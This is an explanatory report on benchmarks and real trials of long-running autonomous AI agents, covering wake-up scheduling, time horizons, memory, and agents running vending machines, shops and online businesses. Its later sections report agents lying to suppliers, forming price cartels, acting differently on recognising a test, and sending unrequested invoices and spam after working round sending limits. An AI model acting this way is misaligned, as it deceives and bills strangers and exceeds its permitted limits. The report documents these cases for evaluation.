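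Waking too often can be just as damaging under a hard budget. On the same task, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a schedule ran out of money after an average of 23% of the month.

Running several agents in parallel reduced the damage from bad starts. Jin and colleagues started three agents at once, accepted each day's actions only from the one with the best record so far, and dropped the weaker ones on days 2 and 7. On the popularity task, this raised the score for both models tested under all three waking methods, by 6.7 points on average, and cost 1.61 times as much. It made no consistent difference on breakout news, where early choices mattered less. A daily note on past actions and their results had a larger average gain on the popularity task, 8.2 points, but it lowered the score in one of the six comparisons. Scores varied too much between runs for these results to show which method is better.

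Both methods need quick feedback. Reddit comment counts provide it because they are public within a day, but the shop's agent might not learn for weeks that a summary was wrong. The parallel method also requires actions that the harness can hold back until it has picked the best one. Otherwise, three agents could each send a customer the same refund.

### Waiting for minutes or hours

SentinelBench tests shorter waits. It has 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications, such as an email service and a stock-trading site, where scripted events unfold over ten minutes. An agent might have to report when a share reaches $500, or apply for a job when a suitable one appears. In 20 tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting at the end. An agent that always claimed near the end that the event had occurred could pass many of the other tasks, but it would fail these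 20.

Maldaner and colleagues compared a sleep tool with a watcher built into the harness. The watcher reads the page once a second and asks the model about any new text. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested:

| Longest wait | Method | Success | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Watcher | 75% | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
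| 10 minutes | Sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
| 40 minutes | Watcher | 69% | $0.48 | 55 seconds |
| 40 minutes | Sleep | 56% | $4.65 | 39 seconds |

Much of the extra cost came from how the agents used the sleep tool, often sleeping for only five to ten seconds or not at all. They also gave up early. In the ten-minute version, they passed 70% of the tasks where nothing happened, compared with 95% for agents with the watcher.

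The watcher did worse than sleep (50% against 60%) on tasks where the agent had to act, for instance by opening messages to look for an attachment. A program that watches one page can miss content that has to be opened from that page. This may be one reason watchers had a clearer advantage here than in ReLiveGym, where the evidence was spread across many news articles and the agents wrote their own filters.

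Reminding agents to check sources such as email helps only a little. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) gave eight models 81 tasks to do over a simulated week, such as taking medicine at 9 p.m. or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some cues appeared only if the agent checked a particular source, such as its email. With a reminder every 30 minutes, agents completed 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a source other than the clock, the best result for a single agent. But actions at the wrong time rose from 199 to 489, and the average F1 score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%.

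Agents that could switch the reminders on and off scored 65.1%. Most of that gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven models gained only 1.5 points on average.

### When thinking takes too long

ReLiveGym's clock stops while the model thinks, but the clock in Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, keeps running. In one of their timed tasks, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5, a model from 2025, did better on ordinary multi-step tasks when it reasoned more, but worse on timed ones:

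| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Multi-step tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When thinking took no simulated time, the high setting passed 34.4% of the timed tasks. Slow reasoning therefore caused many of the failures, but about two-thirds of the tasks were too hard even without the delay. Newer models would probably reason faster and solve more of the tasks. A few minutes of thinking would hardly matter for the payment company's four-hour deadline, but could make an agent miss a three-minute one.

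### What a replay cannot test

Replays make comparisons fair because every agent faces the same month and the record shows what happened next. But the recorded world doesn't react to the agent. A Reddit post gets the same comments whether or not the agent recommends it, and a market price moves the same way whatever the agent predicts. If the shop's agent sent a refund two weeks late, a real customer might complain, dispute the charge with the bank or stop buying. A recorded customer would do what they did in the original month, so a replay can't show how one late action creates more work later.

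In some simulated worlds, such as Gaia2, an event can depend on an earlier one. For example, a friend might respond to a proposed property viewing by suggesting another time. But people wrote these events in advance, and the simulated friend doesn't lose patience with an agent that keeps replying late.

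## How performance changes as runs get longer

In a longer run, an agent has more chances to make a mistake, and more text builds up in the model's context window. Late in a run, most of that text is the agent's own output and the results of its earlier calls. Suppose the shop's agent kept one conversation going from night to night. If it started with 5,000 tokens of instructions and added 1,000 with each of its forty calls a night, it would fill a 200,000-token window on the fifth night.

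### How long runs go wrong

Suppose the owner has told the agent to refund a customer only if two charges carry the same order number. On the second night, the agent mistakes two orders for one and refunds a regular customer who bought the same $12 bag of coffee twice. The mistake stays in the conversation, where nothing distinguishes it from a correct refund, and the agent treats it as a precedent. On the fifth night, the harness makes room by having the model summarise the conversation. The summary includes "refund duplicate charges" but leaves out the order number. From then on, the agent refunds anyone who pays the same amount twice in a day. Its goal has drifted without anyone giving it a new one. If the payment company rejects one of these refunds, the agent may also get stuck in a loop, repeatedly resending the request with small changes.

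Some of these problems appeared in *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran a survival game for seven hours. Fourteen models, all using Claude Code as their harness, each controlled one character in a shared world. They had to find food, make tools, build a shelter and fight. No person stepped in, though the harness sent a short prompt to continue at fixed intervals. The scores came from the game's own records.

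The agents usually recovered from problems the game reported. Every agent that ran out of food found more, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one. Recovery could be slow, though. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 rejections before seven of its building-site commands succeeded.

The agents were worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them. A shelter needs 37 pieces, which take hundreds of actions to gather and assemble, and a door lock, which takes two units of wood and one stone. The game's guide describes both on the same page. Five agents finished all 37 pieces, but only three fitted the lock. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on as soon as the game's counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents focused on the pieces, while nothing tracked the lock. The shop's agent might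 similarly match every order but forget to email the summary. Each model had only one run, so these results can't show how often agents skip a last step or which models do it most.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, relates performance to the length of a task. Its time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. For most tasks, METR has several professionals attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent several times on every task and fits the curve

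log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's 50% time horizon at about 4 minutes. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours at 50% for Claude Opus 4.6.

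Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The article gives no success rate for that figure. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original paper.

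According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a one-week horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for a week. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, since METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If a bookkeeper needs two hours for a shop's nightly reconciliation, a month of reconciliations is still a two-hour task. But the agent's notes can carry a mistake from one night to the next, and a time horizon doesn't measure that effect.

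The estimates for strong models are also rough. METR's older suite of 228 tasks included 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours from that suite unreliable. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

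Horizon estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

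Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that they were 40–100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons on the work the companies actually give their models. Faisal reports these estimates as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. They relied on a separate index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

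### The constant-hazard model

An owner who needs a service to work on 99 nights out of 100 would want to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in 2025 that gives an estimate. It assumes that the agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, however much it has already done. If that risk, called the hazard, is h per minute, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

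success = e^(−h × t)

Success is 1/2 when t equals the 50% horizon, T50. That makes h equal to ln 2 / T50, so

success = 2^(−t/T50)

For any success rate p, the matching task length is therefore

t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

| Success rate | Length as a share of T50 | If T50 is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes |

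If the model is right, an agent that completes half of its week-long tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half an hour or less.

The model can account for recovery if the agent repairs the same share of its errors throughout the run. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps, repairing 90% of those errors raises T50 from 34 steps to about 346, but the 80% and 99% horizons remain the same fractions of T50.

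METR's figures for GPT-5 don't fit the constant-hazard model well. Under that model, a T50 of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both of its GPT-5 figures, falls more gradually. It gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, compared with 2 minutes in the constant-hazard model, and a 24% chance of success on tasks four times as long as T50, compared with 6%. Both 99% figures are extrapolations, and the fourfold gap between them is a reason not to rely on either.

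A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a roughly even chance of success, only a few percent of tasks would give the same result all six times. An owner's job could belong to any of these groups, so repeated trials of that job are better evidence than a success rate calculated from a horizon.

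The hazard can also change during a run. It rises if errors lead to more errors, and it can fall if the agent learns. In ASIWorld, the stronger agents spent the early part of the run reading guides and debugging scripts, and made rapid progress once the scripts worked. Agents that issued most commands one at a time made some early progress and then stalled.

### Reliability on short and long tasks

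Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared ten models with downloadable weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks equally into four groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5–30 minutes, 30–120 minutes, and longer. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two agent designs, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The study proposes four measures:

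- The reliability decay curve plots the chance that every repeated attempt succeeds against the length of the task.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variation in success on long tasks by the variation on short ones.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for each subtask that the agent completes, weighted by importance.
- The meltdown onset point is the first step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes disorganised.

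Average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1, depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Performance on document tasks hardly declined as tasks got longer, probably because a task that is long for a person can be short for an agent. A document task that takes someone 45–60 minutes may need only 4–8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15–25. No run in the study went beyond 70 steps, so the study can't show how performance changes over days of service.

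Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster on longer tasks than it would if the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task, because an agent that has made one error tends to make more. They assume that a task in the 30–120 minute group is equivalent to four of the shortest tasks. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so it should have passed 0.758⁴ = 33% of the 30–120 minute group, but it passed only 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts, including DeepSeek V3, which passed 84.8% against a prediction of 74%.

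Measuring task length in human time lowers the predicted success rates further. Even if every task in the shortest group took the full five minutes and every task in the 30–120 minute group took only 30, a constant hazard would predict average success of 36% in the longer group. The actual average was 50.5%.

The study also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing any subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But an agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longest tasks may start with harder steps. Errors probably do compound in some runs, but these results are weak evidence of how much.

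On the longest tasks, the meltdown measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these two models earned the most partial credit. The rates for the other eight models were 0–4%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. The measure may also flag good work as a breakdown. It uses the entropy of the last five tool calls, which is zero if all five use the same tool and rises as they spread across more tools. At the study's threshold, four different tools in five calls are enough to count as disorganised. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, runs a test, writes a fix and reads the file again could therefore be flagged, while one stuck repeating a single call would not be.

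The variance amplification factor was also highest for the strongest models, and Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models with a high value. That advice is doubtful, because the factor mostly follows from the success rates. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is 50%, so a model that falls from 94% on shorter tasks to 83% on longer ones gets a factor of about 2.5. A model that succeeded equally often on both would get a factor of 1.

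### Fresh sessions, notes and checks

The harness can limit the damage from a long history by starting each night with an empty conversation and a page of notes. For the shop, the page should include the owner's refund rule in its original wording, a list of refunds issued, any open questions and the next step. Copying the rule from a file that the agent can't edit would keep it from being shortened to "refund duplicate charges" in a summary. A list of required outputs, including the 6 a.m. email, would serve the same purpose for the agent as the piece counter did in ASIWorld.

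Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and starting afresh for each. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest, and they estimate that splitting could eliminate this drop. But a split task succeeds only if every part does. If a task has four parts that each succeed 92.9% of the time, all four succeed only 74% of the time, which is worse than the 79.8% for doing the task in one go.

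Splitting a task helps if something checks each part before the next begins. If the check catches every failure and the agent can retry once with the same chance of success, each part succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole task 98%. The benefit depends on the checker, so code rather than a model judge should compare the refunds with the payment records where possible.

**Notes within a task.** The second agent design in Khanal and colleagues' study had a scratchpad where the agent could save notes, and the harness put all of them into every later prompt. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the scratchpad reduced partial credit for six of the ten models and made little difference for the other four. The largest losses were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2. Each note used up a step and lengthened every later prompt, in runs limited to 120,000 input tokens. The agents could also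 see the conversation history, so most notes could only repeat it. These results are a reason not to add a scratchpad to a short run, but the experiment didn't test notes that carry information into a fresh session.

**Lessons carried between tasks.** Memory did better in Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*. Their system has the model review records of its own past runs and write one to three short lessons from each. The model then merges lessons that say the same thing into guidelines, and the harness gives these to the agent in later tasks. This is called self-distilled memory because no stronger model or person writes the lessons. The researchers tested it on 168 AppWorld tasks, separate from those the lessons came from:

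| Model | Tasks completed without memory | With all its guidelines | Number of guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 |

These results show that memory can stop an agent from repeating old mistakes, such as reading only the first page of a list, in new tasks. The tasks are short, at about 18 steps each for DeepSeek, so the results don't show whether memory prevents decline within a long run. Only the gains for DeepSeek and gpt-oss are clear, because Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise.

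The best amount of memory depended on the model. gpt-oss did better with about 29 guidelines chosen for each task (55.4%) than with all 199. DeepSeek kept improving as the researchers added more guidelines. It gained 9.5 points with its full set of 191, but only 2.9 when the researchers had its lessons condensed into 12 rules. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 were each based on a single lesson, and a short summary tends to drop these. The full set increased DeepSeek's token use per task by 78%. The 47 guidelines based on at least two lessons increased it by 27% and gained 5.9 points.

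Memory therefore seems most useful when it gives the agent information missing from its current context, and when the model can pick out what applies. A note that the payment company sends charges in pages of 100 would help the shop's agent every night, while a running commentary on tonight's orders would mostly take up space.

Memory can also spread a mistake. One of DeepSeek's guidelines, supported by many of its past runs, was to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service's default was 5, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without memory. A person had to find the guideline and reword it. A lesson can come up in many past runs and still be wrong, and Jayaram and colleagues would not let an agent update its memory unattended without a signal that its lessons are correct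 or recent.

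## Businesses run by agents, in simulation and in reality

Running a business involves nearly everything an unattended agent has to do. The agent must order stock, remember what it ordered, pay its bills, answer customers and keep going for months. The final bank balance is an easy score, but a low balance can come from three kinds of failure. In an operational failure, the agent stalls, loses an order or acts on a false belief, such as thinking an empty shelf is full. In a commercial failure, the agent runs well but too few people buy at a price that covers the costs. In a conduct failure, the agent lies to people, spams them or bills them for nothing.

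Suppose the shop's agent took over the whole business and lost $200 in its first month. A better harness might keep it from losing orders, but wouldn't create demand for unpopular coffee. An agent that sends false invoices could cost the owner far more than $200.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. It starts with $500 and owes $2 a day for the location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates prices by email, and places orders. Goods arrive at a storage room, and the agent moves them into the machine. Customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash itself. The score is the account balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock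 doesn't count.

Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, and it added problems from that business to the simulation. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to replace the agreed deal with a worse one. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent needs its tools for notes and reminders because a simulated year takes 3,000–6,000 messages. The leaderboard averages five runs per model.

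The fee totals $730 over the year, so an idle agent would use up its $500 by day 250. Its run would end soon afterwards, because the test stops any agent that misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

Agents in the original Vending-Bench, from early 2025, often broke down. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model fell into failure loops and rarely got out of them. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments*, one agent couldn't stop an ordinary daily rental charge, became convinced that it was the victim of a cybercrime, and sent the FBI a series of reports in capital letters. ZenML links these breakdowns to a lack of training on very long conversations, and says newer models cope better, though they still decline somewhat.

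The best models of 2026 use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign of decline in them. What also sets them apart is how cheaply they buy, either because they keep negotiating or because they find better suppliers. These are selected scores, including the newest ones from November 2026, which appear in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report:

| Model | Average balance after a year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
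|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads, but its $970 advantage over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the ±$1,074 margin Andon Labs reports for Astra's average. The scores also leave out model fees, which come to $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting them would narrow Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to $380.

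Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks. The leading agent, Gemini 4 Carbon, reaches about a quarter of that. The best agents now run steadily, so most of the remaining gap is probably commercial, with agents paying too much, stocking the wrong things or selling too little.

Claude Fable 5.2 may have done badly partly because it recognised the test. It recalled from the paper on the test's original version that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up, and it took a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders, which ruled out wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks this caution explains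 only part of the low score, and the model also had trouble keeping track of things. Still, an agent that thinks its customers are fictional may treat them better or worse than it would treat real ones.

### Lies and cartels

An agent can also raise its balance by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up, because models often misremember prices. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, so the lie earned money and improved the score.

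GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which is worse than a single lie because every later day of the run starts from that policy. But agents don't need to lie to score well. Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie, and Astra finished about $6,300 ahead of Opus 5.5.

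Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can undercut one another, trade, or agree to keep prices high. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. In four games among the three newer models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three made less than they had alone, as one would expect when agents compete for the same customers.

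### A simulated start-up with dishonest clients

A vending agent that sets a price too high sees sales drop the next day. In YC-Bench, the test by He and colleagues, consequences are slower and harder to trace. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 in starting capital. It chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns them to a fixed staff whose speed varies by type of work, and pays wages every month. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. Each completed contract raises the wages of the employees who worked on it, so an agent that takes many small jobs can end up with a payroll it can't afford. Working repeatedly for one client builds trust, which reduces the work on later contracts by up to half.

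About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. These clients pay well and nothing marks them as dishonest, so the agent has to learn from its own failures whom to avoid. It also has to write their names in a scratchpad, because the harness otherwise keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation.

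Twelve models each ran the company three times. Only three consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at one-eleventh of the model cost, and GPT-5.4 also averaged over $1 million. Two more made a profit on average. The other seven finished below $200,000, and several went bankrupt at least once.

Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Half of the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than random picking would have, and in two-thirds of runs the agent never recorded a client to avoid. Use of the scratchpad was the best predictor of success. Khanal and colleagues found that a scratchpad often lowered scores, but their agents could still see the whole conversation, while agents in YC-Bench lose whatever they don't write down after 20 turns. With only twelve models tested, the link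 between scratchpad use and success may partly exist because stronger models take better notes and would have done well anyway.

Bankruptcy in YC-Bench is therefore often an operational failure, in which the agent forgets something it had the evidence to know. Neither simulation can test much of the commercial side, because the marketplace always has another contract and someone is always walking past the machine. An agent running a real business may first have to find customers.

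### Project Vend and its successors

Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend in mid-2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small vending shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business entirely on its own. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Claudius traded badly and went through an identity crisis. The bad trading was mainly a commercial failure, and the identity crisis mainly an operational one.

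By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and took customers' requests on Slack, a workplace chat service. An agent could pay Andon Labs' staff to restock a machine or help with an order. The machines therefore depended on people, but the accounts included part of that help as an expense.

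Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people quickly manipulated the agent running a later machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This failure doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because the agent kept running, there was plenty of demand, and the customers were the ones who behaved badly. Simulated customers in Vending-Bench 2 demand refunds, but a room full of reporters can keep trying new arguments until one works.

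In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

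Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people in the first weeks. It also made mistakes with the staff schedule and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put early revenue at only $2,000. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said in the same article that Luna could do each task but might lack something more strategic.

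In August, Luna "fired" an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it. Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Pandey adds that the experiment revealed agents' difficulty in acting without a direct prompt. Ordinary code could help with both operational weaknesses, the forgotten policy and the need for prompts. For example, a weekly job could give Luna the time sheets and the original text of the policy.

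The local news site SFGate visited in September and found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast, according to Slashdot. Schäfer also reports losses, though the employees seemed content. The shop was still open after five months. It is hard to say how much Luna contributed to the losses, because many new shops lose money and the trial had no second shop with a human manager and the same budget.

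By early May 2026, Andon Labs also had a café in Stockholm. The company had signed the lease and given an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the first two weeks as a success. Early sales are weak evidence that the business is sound, because some customers probably came to see a café run by an AI.

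Mona's orders were less successful. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

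The agent was wrong about the kitchen, but these orders went through without an error message, much like the quiet faults in controlled tests. The baristas noticed the mistake because they were in the kitchen. An agent running an unstaffed warehouse might have kept placing orders like these.

### Twenty-four hours with an app

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email account and $350, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. After 1,129 tool calls, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left.

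The missing $99.50 matches the price of 50 testers whom the agent hired to raise the user count. It offered them an incentive to pay for the app. It also spammed people who had tried a test version, and it changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours, ending at zero. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The bank and card balances account for less than a quarter of that, and the rest may be the cost of running the model.

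The trial also had an operational failure when the Chrome browser used up all of the computer's memory. Nothing in the record suggests that the agent noticed. The machine froze for three hours, an eighth of the trial, until the operating system restarted, so availability was at most 87.5%. A few lines of code to monitor memory and restart the browser would probably have prevented the freeze.

Other obstacles were not the agent's fault. Bot checks kept it off several websites, advertising platforms rejected its logins, and the bank's card service was broken, which the organisers hadn't caught in testing. When the agent couldn't get the card's security code, it kept looking for other ways to pay, the kind of persistence that tests of recovery reward. It tried a second card, but the login for that one had expired, and the agent signed back in with the wrong email address, whose wallet was empty.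 It then tried a bank transfer, and finally emailed the testing company to ask for payment instructions.

### Seventy-two hours with seven models

Persistence did harm in the second trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). In August 2026, seven models each got $300, a Mac mini and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agent with Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software projects and emailed the owners. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another provider, which blocked it after 113 more messages. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails customers whenever someone sends them an invoice. Over the rest of its run, it sent strangers 50 invoices for work they hadn't ordered. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its reasoning, the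 agent called Stripe a legitimate workaround, treating a limit on spam as a fault in the delivery system.

Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum and advertised a CV-writing service to them. One recipient reported getting up to three advertisements a day. After it too reached its sending limit, Grok sent unrequested invoices totalling $81 by the same route. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices. Without human monitoring, some recipients might have paid.

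Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and the one with the Muse model slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Agents that set their own wake-up times had made similar mistakes in ReLiveGym's replayed events.

Together, the seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok paid itself. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, plus about $2,800 on model calls. Each would have needed roughly $450 in revenue within three days to break even, almost 90% of it to pay for the model.

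Zero revenue might look like proof that nobody wanted the products, but hardly anyone saw them. The agents' advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and Bottleneck Labs counted 11 genuine visitors. Suppose a well-run online business sells to 4% of its visitors. The chance of no sales from 11 visitors is then

0.96¹¹ = 64%

so even a good business would most likely have sold nothing. The agents failed at reaching customers, and the trial says little about whether customers would have bought.

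GPT-5.6 Sol earned no revenue in either trial, although it turns $500 into $9,619 in Vending-Bench 2. Part of the difference is that the trials were far shorter than the simulated year. The simulation also leaves out the hardest part of the real task, since its vending machine is already in a place where people pass and the agent never has to prove to a website that it's human.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

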